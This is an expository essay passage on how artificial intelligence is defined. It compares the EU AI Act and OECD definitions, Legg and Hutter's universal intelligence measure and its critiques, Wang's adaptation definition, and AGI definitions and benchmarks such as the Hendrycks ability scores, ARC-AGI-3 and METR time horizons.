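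The two bodies differ slightly on when inference takes place. The OECD writes that inferring how to generate outputs should be understood as "also" referring to the phase in which people build the system, so inference during use counts too. On that view, Deep Blue infers during the game. The Commission writes in paragraph 29 that the phrase refers to the building phase. Deep Blue would then not qualify as AI, because its engineers had settled its method before the first move. An early expert system would be excluded for the same reason, though, so the Commission does not apply this stricter reading consistently.

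The OECD can more easily define AI broadly because its definition imposes no duties. The OECD sees a continuum with "no clear red line" between AI and other software. It warns that a simple system may be risky, although its safety may be easier to establish. The Commission has to draw a line because companies need to know whether they must comply.

### The Commission's defence and the courts

The Commission anticipated some of these objections. It writes that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, that each system needs its own assessment, and that no complete list of AI systems is possible. The guidelines are also non-binding and "designed to evolve over time", according to the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025). The criticism has had little visible effect so far, since the sentences on long use, performance and basic data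 processing that the ICCL quoted in February 2025 are still in the version the Commission adopted in July.

The Commission also points out that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The definition therefore matters little for chess programs, whose makers would probably have no duties even if their programs were AI, but it matters for credit scores and asylum decisions, where it determines whether strict duties apply. It also limits the Act's prohibitions. The ban on harmful social scoring, for example, covers only AI systems, so an authority that deducted points from citizens under hand-written rules might not breach it. Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, would still apply.

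*How many neurons must a system compute* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) calls the result a "regulatory cliff", because a system is either AI or entirely outside the Act. It proposes that scrutiny increase with a system's autonomy and adaptability. This would soften the border, but a fixed scorecard would then receive little scrutiny, even though its score may decide whether a family can buy a home. The Act's list of high-risk uses is a better guide to such effects, but it covers only systems that meet the definition of AI.

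Shrishak notes that national regulators may read the Act differently from the Commission. A scorecard could then count as AI in one member state and not in another until the Court of Justice decides. As of early November 2026, the Court does not appear to have interpreted the definition. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered to the Court that month, addresses a dispute about Google's Gemini chatbot, but the case concerns copyright.

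Two Bulgarian cases come closer. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, believes they are the first at the Court to invoke the Act directly. Both rely on Article 86, and Smith expects neither to succeed under it for now. One comes from an insurance dispute and concerns whether software used in expert reports is a high-risk AI system, according to the legal tracker PAI.

The other case began when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86. The Sofia court has sent 17 questions to the Court of Justice. If the billing software only multiplies minutes by a tariff, it follows rules that people wrote and probably does not meet the definition of AI, even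 though it determines what the customer owes.

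## Definitions that leave humans out

Anyone who applies the EU's definition of an AI system has to distinguish the rules people wrote from those the machine inferred. Some researchers have instead tried to define intelligence without referring to people, so that the same definition fits a person, a dog, a robot and a chess program. The best-known attempts are the rational agent, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical score for "universal intelligence", and Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

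### Rational agents

Russell and Norvig's textbook treats AI mainly as the study of rational agents. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and it is rational if it pursues its goals as well as its information and resources allow. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) quotes a similar definition by the computer scientist David Poole. For Poole, an intelligent agent does what suits its circumstances and goal, learns from experience, and makes appropriate choices "given perceptual limitations and finite computation".

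The allowance for limited information matters because a rational choice can turn out badly. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After twelve rounds, a sensible player has learned to say yes, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. The player who is shot still chose rationally, because nothing in the first twelve rounds gave any sign of the danger. The same reasoning applies to limited time. A chess program with ten seconds for a move is rational if it uses them well, even if it would have found a better move in an hour.

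One can apply this definition without knowing how people play chess or whether they need intelligence to do so. But it is at least as over-inclusive as Minsky's. It would include a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches the heating on and off to keep the room at 20 degrees about as well as its one sensor allows.

One reply is that a thermostat doesn't really have a goal. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) examines McCarthy's later view that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and treats having a goal as depending partly on how an observer looks at a system. Someone who uses a thermostat sees it as trying to maintain a temperature, while an electrician who repairs it may see only a switch that opens and closes. If that is right, the reply excludes the thermostat only for some observers, and it brings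 a person back into the definition as the observer who decides what has goals.

McCarthy treated intelligence as a matter of degree, found in "people, many animals and some machines", so a thermostat could have a very small amount or none. This is fine for a science, but a statute needs a threshold, and the rational-agent definition does not provide one. That definition also makes a system's status as AI depend on how well it performs. A hiring program that reliably picks the worst candidates is a poor rational agent, but a law on AI should certainly cover it. The OECD's definition has much the same parts but does not require the system to perform well, which makes it more suitable for a safety rule.

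### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter wanted to express intelligence as a number that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because it compares a person with a population whose average is set at 100, while some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes with every new product. Legg and Hutter instead collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, looked for common features, and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

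To turn this into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent a goal. People can explain a task to each other in words, but psychologists can't explain one to a rat, so they give it food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter use rewards for every agent. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and this repeats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins in each round, and the agent guesses how many will show heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" wins half the time, while an agent that always guesses "two" wins a quarter of the time.

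The score adds up an agent's results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
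- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many.
- Υ(π), with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

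The environments need unequal weights because equal weights on infinitely many of them would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, but its fifth value is 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer, and agents that make the same kind of guess score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights. The weights are also their answer to the argument against general intelligence that Chollet bases on the "no free lunch" theorem, which applies only if every problem counts equally.

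Deep Blue does badly on this measure because it plays one fairly complicated game superbly but would fail in environments simple enough for a short program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well in which situations. Deep Blue would clearly count as AI under Minsky's definition, so removing humans from the definition changes which machines look impressive.

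An agent's score does not depend on how the agent works. A huge table of prepared answers would count as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments, and Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

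### How a change of language reverses the ranking

The length of a program depends on its programming language. A task that takes one line in one language may take twenty in another. Legg and Hutter therefore measure complexity relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Whoever uses the formula has to choose this machine.

A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and a maze with a complexity of 5 bits. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) The guessing game's weight is 2^(−3), or 1/8, and the maze's is 2^(−5), or 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the guessing game and 0.2 in the maze. Agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Their totals are:

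A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32 ≈ 0.119

B: 0.5 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.094

A is therefore the more intelligent agent. On another reference machine, the maze could have the short program. If the two complexities are swapped, B scores much higher than A, even though both agents behave exactly as before.

| Reference machine | Guessing game | Maze | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.119 | 0.094 |
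| Alternative | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.053 | 0.141 |

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that one reference machine can always imitate another by first running a translation program, so changing machines lengthens the description of any environment by at most the length of that program. In the example, two bits would be enough. Such a constant is harmless for many purposes, such as describing a long file, but in the formula for universal intelligence each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The environments with the shortest programs dominate the total, and two bits make the most difference there. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple, but they did not prove it, and they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the right machine.

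Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights lets it score almost as high as any agent can. To favour the agent that does nothing, they give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, and then never gives another reward.

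The same method can give AIXI a low intelligence score. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Defenders can answer that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. Allowing only machines that need a short translator to imitate an ordinary one would not exclude the rigged machine, which needs only about seven extra bits if the agent is to keep doing nothing until its expected reward falls below 0.01. The translator in the other direction is also short, because it requires a description of the agent's policy, and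 "do nothing" is a short description. Somebody would also still have to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they imitate one another, and proved that his method has no solution.

The result refutes the idea that the mathematics alone makes the ranking objective. Legg and Hutter hoped that sensible reference machines would mostly produce similar rankings of real agents, and they may still be right, because the result does not show otherwise.

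Another defect of the score is that nobody can calculate it. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter call their formula a definition rather than a test, and compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. No finite set of checks can prove a sequence random, but mathematicians don't therefore define randomness by the checks they happen to have. The comparison is reasonable for a theory, but a regulator could only use an approximation, and would have to defend its choice of approximation to the companies that failed it.

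### The same test for people and a program

Approximations exist. Before Legg and Hutter published their formula, José Hernández-Orallo had built a test from letter sequences, graded by a measure of complexity that is computable because it counts a program's running time as well as its length. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j, whose next letter is m, has a complexity of 9. People's results on the test looked sensible. But as Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) point out in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, fairly simple programs can score well on ordinary IQ tests, and sequence puzzles have the same weakness.

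In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test that uses environments with rewards, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ran a simplified version on 20 people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, and on Q-learning, a standard program that estimates from experience how much reward each action brings in each situation. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

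Each test had seven environments, ranging from three cells to nine. The player moved from cell to cell, and so did two other characters, Good and Evil. These two followed fixed, repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. Players could see everything except which character was which. Both appeared on the screen as neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones would have helped the people but not the program. Players had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest. The researchers expected a person to take about 20 minutes to make all 350 moves in the test.

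| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (from −1 to 1) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

A player that moves at random can expect an average reward of 0, so the people and the program had both learned something. The program's small lead was not statistically significant. More complex patterns lowered both scores, and apparently lowered the program's more consistently. This may be because people could use what they had learned in one environment in the next, while the program started afresh each time.

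The researchers also gave the program an advantage by trying 400 combinations of its two main settings, for 1,000 sessions each, and using the best. And 20 people are too few to establish that two averages are equal. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues nevertheless thought that these problems did not explain the result and that the test was not general enough. They blamed the weighting, which makes very simple environments so likely that players have little chance to build on earlier knowledge, interact with others or do much else that intelligence might be good for. In a companion paper, they proposed a "more realistic" way of choosing environments.

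They distrust the test because Q-learning equals university staff on it, and they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent". Most people would agree with that judgement, but it uses the known difference between people and a simple program to check a test that was meant to avoid taking people as the standard. If Q-learning had scored far below the people, they would presumably have counted that as a success. Legg and Hutter check their formula in a similar, though milder, way, by showing that it ranks a few simple programs "as we would intuitively expect".

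### Adapting without enough knowledge

Wang (2019) disagrees with these definitions about what intelligence is for, but doesn't object to their leaving people out. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system has to adjust to its environment without knowing enough to be sure of the right answer or having the time or memory to work everything out. A doctor in an emergency ward works under these conditions all day. The definition excludes a pocket calculator because its designers gave it everything it needs for any sum it accepts, regardless of whether people need intelligence to do arithmetic.

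Wang reached this definition by requiring that a good working definition be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. He accepts that rival definitions have theoretical and practical value, but regards some of them as incompatible because they give researchers different objectives.

AIXI shows that Wang's definition is incompatible with Legg and Hutter's. It has the highest universal intelligence possible, but by Wang's definition it is not intelligent, because it has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter had criticised an earlier version of Wang's definition on this point. They argued that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them. They also argued that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were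 intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities to learn and solve problems would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

Wang treats scarce resources as a condition under which a system has to work, and both the rat and the person work under it. The rat is a good objection to definitions of intelligence as results divided by resources, but not to his. The argument about powerful machines is harder to answer. A machine that could solve any problem by checking every possibility would be extraordinarily useful and, if badly used, just as dangerous, so a definition that excluded it would be a poor basis for a safety rule. However, no such machine exists, and Wang was writing for researchers.

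Wang's definition also raises a more practical difficulty with systems that stop learning before they go on sale. A spam filter with fixed weights still counts as AI in EU law, but it no longer adapts, so on a strict reading of Wang's definition it is the product of an intelligent process rather than an intelligent system. Language models are a borderline case because, although their weights are normally fixed in use, they adjust their answers to instructions and examples within a conversation, which might count as short-lived adaptation.

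In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of replies to Wang. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) wrote that Wang's definition captured many key components of intelligence but should give slightly more weight to success at tasks. People call an animal or a human expert intelligent partly because of what it can do. A surgeon who performs a familiar operation perfectly has nearly all the knowledge she needs, yet few would deny that her intelligence plays a part. Someone who tries a new method after every failure and never succeeds is adapting, in a sense, but would impress few people. The change would also bring Wang's definition closer to reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and so to Legg and Hutter's definition.

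Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang set out to define AI but defined only intelligence, and that even this is a theory of what intelligence is rather than a definition. The first objection applies equally to Legg and Hutter, and it matters for law. People also adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, so a statute that used Wang's phrase would have to add what makes a system artificial, which would raise the same questions about designers as "designed by humans" does. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, notes that "artificial intelligence" names both a research field and some of its products. This may explain the omission, since researchers in the field already know that their subject is machines.

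Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, calls Wang's article thoughtful and observes that it argues for both a definition and Wang's own research project, a reasoning system called NARS. Legg and Hutter likewise derived their score from the mathematics of AIXI, which then received the highest score. A definition can be right even if it suits the person who proposes it, but Wang's criterion of fruitful research makes such a fit hard to avoid, because people tend to find the kind of research they already do fruitful. A definition for a whole field probably has to be looser than Wang's or Legg and Hutter's, as Stone's title suggests.

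### What people still choose

Legg and Hutter claim that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric". Their formula contains no human standard, but a person who uses it has to make several choices that it leaves open. The most technical is the choice of reference machine.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the reward, but they concede that the physical universe "does not have any notion of reward for particular agents". They considered making the reward part of the agent, but rejected this because the agent could then give itself the maximum reward, much as a person might take drugs. They think a separate system that judged the state of the world would be more accurate, but they left it out for simplicity. In an actual test, somebody has to build that system, and the measure of success they choose can greatly affect the result. Legg and Hutter note, in discussing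 research on animals, that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

The formula includes every environment a computer could simulate, which makes the choice of environments look less arbitrary, but most of them have nothing to do with life on Earth. Hibbard (2014) remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving software would drive better because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, though AIXI would beat it in environments unrelated to driving. Anyone who cares about driving has to give roads more weight than the formula does. A practical test can include only a sample of environments, and its designers may favour those suited to their own senses without noticing. For example, rats learn some relationships much more easily by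 smell than by sight, so a test with coloured lights would underrate them.

One could try to avoid the weights by calling one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter had shown that no agent beats AIXI in this sense, but Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of every agent, including one that does nothing. Whenever two agents would act differently, some computable environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other forever, so each agent does better than the other somewhere. Ranking agents over all environments therefore requires someone to choose weights.

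Wang (2022) argues in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that one can sometimes say that one system is more intelligent than another without being able to measure either, because some pairs may not be comparable and intelligence may have no natural unit. Agents A and B, for example, may not be comparable until someone chooses how to weight the tasks, because one is better at the guessing game and the other at the maze.

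Defenders of these definitions reply that people can choose a definition without making humans the standard it uses. People chose the freezing point of water as the zero of the Celsius scale, and nobody calls temperature anthropocentric. If human authorship were enough to make a definition anthropocentric, every definition would be, and the word would not distinguish between them. Legg and Hutter also defend their definition by pointing out that every general model of computation anyone has proposed can compute the same things, which suggests that computation is a basic concept and not a product of one culture or species.

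This answer is largely convincing about anthropocentrism, but it leaves out a difference between temperature scales and reference machines. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer, whereas changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. The measure therefore depends on a choice, but that choice need not favour people. Leike and Hutter's rigged weights, for example, favour an agent that does nothing. There is stronger evidence of anthropocentrism in how researchers check such measures, since Insa-Cabrera and colleagues were ready to discard a result because it did not rank people highest.

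Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a more recent commentary in *Nature* by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and their colleague Leon Bergen. They argue that if one makes fair comparisons and avoids "anthropocentric biases", today's AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". In 2007, Legg and Hutter wanted a neutral measure so that they could compare very different systems. Chen and his colleagues use neutrality as a reason to stop requiring machines to have abilities that only happen to accompany intelligence in people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues made the opposite inference in 2011, when a program matched people and they concluded that the test was at fault. Both responses can be sensible, because a language model that writes working software has shown far more than a program that follows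 a symbol around nine cells. But both depend on a prior judgement about how much the machine's performance should count, which a definition without humans in it does not provide.

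## Human level as a threshold: AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), like Minsky's definition of AI, use people as the standard, but they require much more. A chess program meets Minsky's definition by doing one thing that takes intelligence in a person, whereas an AGI has to match people across a wide range of tasks. Anyone defining AGI must therefore decide which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, and how well it has to perform. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the term lasted because it shifted attention from imitating people to being competent in many fields.

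### Work, percentiles and abilities

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition covers any paid work, including physical work such as nursing and building, so a program that reasons brilliantly but can't control a body might not qualify. It ignores abilities without a market price, such as being a good friend. It also doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. A program might draft contracts better than the average adult but worse than any lawyer. The threshold can also move, because work loses economic value once machines do it cheaply, as happened when machines replaced clerks who added up columns of figures.

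Large sums have depended on this threshold. Under the contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI announced AGI and a panel of experts verified the announcement. Scientific American asked how the panel would decide. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions a simpler criterion that the two companies reportedly considered, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that, but a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

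Researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a series of levels in *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023).

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every person |

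"Levels of AGI" rates narrow and general systems separately. It classes Deep Blue as a "virtuoso" narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as only an "emerging" AGI. A "competent" AGI, which comes closest to what people usually mean by AGI, must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Skilled adults are people who have the skill in question. This comparison group matters because a phrasebook would translate Finnish better than 99% of all adults but worse than almost anyone who speaks it. The levels don't cover physical work or measure what a system earns. The paper doesn't list the tasks to test, so two people could place the same model on different levels.

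OpenAI and Google DeepMind both define AGI by tasks. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which researchers use for measurement, from abilities, which they infer from performance on many tasks. It also points out that someone testing abilities no longer has a clearly defined task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this drawback and define AGI by abilities.

| Definition | What it counts | Whom it compares the system with | What it ignores |
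|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | Abilities nobody pays for |
| Google DeepMind's levels | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Adults with the relevant skill | Physical work and earnings |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Physical abilities and specialised know-how |

### Ten abilities and two scores

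Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades from the results of many different tests. When the same people tended to do well on one group of tests, psychologists attributed this to a shared ability. The adapted version has ten broad abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

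| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
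| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

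On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Developers work around the gap by having the model reread a long record of earlier work each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think this one fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated context. They give little credit for workarounds because they want to measure the underlying ability. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, any workaround that got the job done would count in full. The charter's approach makes more sense for an employer who wants a report written, but testing the ability itself is more useful for predicting where the system will fail next.

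*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in one version of the human theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones. They want to measure the mind rather than the body's sensors and muscles. The line is somewhat arbitrary, though, since they exclude touch and motor skills but test musical rhythm and the quick, accurate movement of a mouse pointer.

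Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the equal weights are also a choice. Adding up the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, so a system could reach 90% without being able to store new memories. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Someone who thinks every ability is essential could multiply the ten scores instead of adding them, and GPT-5's result would be zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that gives more weight to balance between abilities.

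The threshold of 100% is harder to defend. A deaf mathematician would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, but nobody would deny that she has general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which goes beyond having a degree. Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100%, even though the definition uses them as its standard. The tests are also in English and assume some cultural knowledge, so that standard is based on adults from a particular part of the world.

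These scores date from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues thought then that no system was likely to reach 100% within a year, and companies have since released considerably stronger models. Two graders could also give the same model different scores, because people grade the tasks by hand and may use the best tests available at the time.

### Chollet's case for the human range

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defends measuring machines against people. Chollet holds that no system can be intelligent across every possible problem, so "general" only means something relative to a stated range of tasks. Physical fitness, similarly, is general within the range of things human bodies do. A fit person can run, climb and swim, but a fitness test need not measure whether they could survive on the surface of Venus.

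Human thought has limits of the same kind. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, which resembles a problem their ancestors had to solve. Chollet reports that they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route, although the two problems look almost identical mathematically. A test meant to measure general intelligence therefore probably has an unstated range of tasks that suits its designer. Chollet would rather state openly that the range is human, because it is the only one whose tasks researchers understand well and because people are available for comparison.

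Chollet also objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can make a system skilled at a task by supplying enough training data or hand-written rules. Deep Blue's victory reflected its engineers' knowledge of chess and computing, but gave little evidence of whether the program could learn anything else. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and amount of practice. A fair comparison requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge, so he limits his own test to knowledge that children acquire very early or perhaps have from birth, such as how to count small numbers, that objects persist, and that some things pursue goals.

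This deals well with the weakness of universal intelligence, the measure whose rankings depend on how the environments are weighted. If somebody has to choose the weights, it's better to choose them in public. But the argument supports stating a range more strongly than it supports choosing the human range. A regulator worried about electricity grids could test systems on attacks against grids without comparing them with people on anything else. Chollet's range also excludes things that people can't do at all, such as working out a protein's shape from its sequence, and some of the most useful and most dangerous abilities of machines may be among them.

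### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

In Chollet's original test, ARC, the test-taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces these puzzles with small games without instructions, so players must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. A perfect score means clearing every game as efficiently as people do.

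People can solve all the games, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when they were released. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses for models from any company. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the limited amount of material it can work with at one time.

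OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test has become too easy to be informative. The Next Web objected in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-ability definition, disputed within days that Astra is AGI, according to the newspaper Expansión.

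The standard harness is the right choice for comparing Astra with a competitor's model, because otherwise a company could gain points by building better software around the same model. The 99.9% figure is more informative about what the technology can do. Customers use a model together with its harness, and most laws apply to the whole system. People playing the games also manage their own context, remembering which buttons they have tried and forgetting what didn't matter. It would be different if OpenAI had built these features with knowledge of the games, since the engineers would have done part of the learning that the test is supposed to measure.

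Even the higher score covers only a small part of the range of human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues placed earlier versions of ARC under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. A model with full marks in that category but otherwise identical to GPT-5 would have reached 60% overall, still far below their threshold.

### Measuring machines in human working time

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares them with people in a different way. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people who complete them. It then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

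p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and k is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour and a 20% chance of completing one that takes sixteen hours. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour, which matters to anyone who needs reliable work.

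The horizon measures how long tasks take people, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. The horizon also depends on which people METR times. In an early check, contractors new to a software project took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes a maintainer an hour may therefore count as a whole day's work, and a model's horizon looks longer when the people in the comparison are slower.

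In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. A horizon measures how much a model can do without classifying it as human-level or not, which avoids the argument about where to put the threshold. But it provides little information about abilities that the tasks don't use.

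The differences between fields can be large. In 2025, METR estimated that models' horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only one to three minutes for on-screen tasks. Machines therefore reach human level at different times for different abilities. They passed people at arithmetic many decades ago and at chess in 1997, but in 2025 GPT-5 still couldn't store a memory.

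The date of AGI therefore depends on how the definition combines abilities. Suppose there are only five abilities, and machines match people at them in 2024, 2025, 2026, 2029 and 2035. If AGI requires most of them, as OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's levels do in different ways, it arrives in 2026. If it requires all of them, as a score of 100% does, it arrives in 2035. By then machines may be far better than people at the other four, so the first system to count as human-level would have very different abilities from a person's.

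People's abilities look even to them only because they use themselves as the standard. As Scientific American points out, humans reason flexibly but can store only as much as fits in a skull, so their abilities would look uneven too if a machine were the standard. For safety, when particular abilities arrive matters more than when AGI does. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this when they list systems that could arrive before or after AGI, such as one that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, or one that can carry out all of AI research without people.

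### Unfair tests and easy tests

Comparisons between machines and people can go wrong even when everyone agrees on which ability to compare. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two mistakes that lead testers to underrate language models. One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, when something else about the test caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a model's success because it uses a different method from people.

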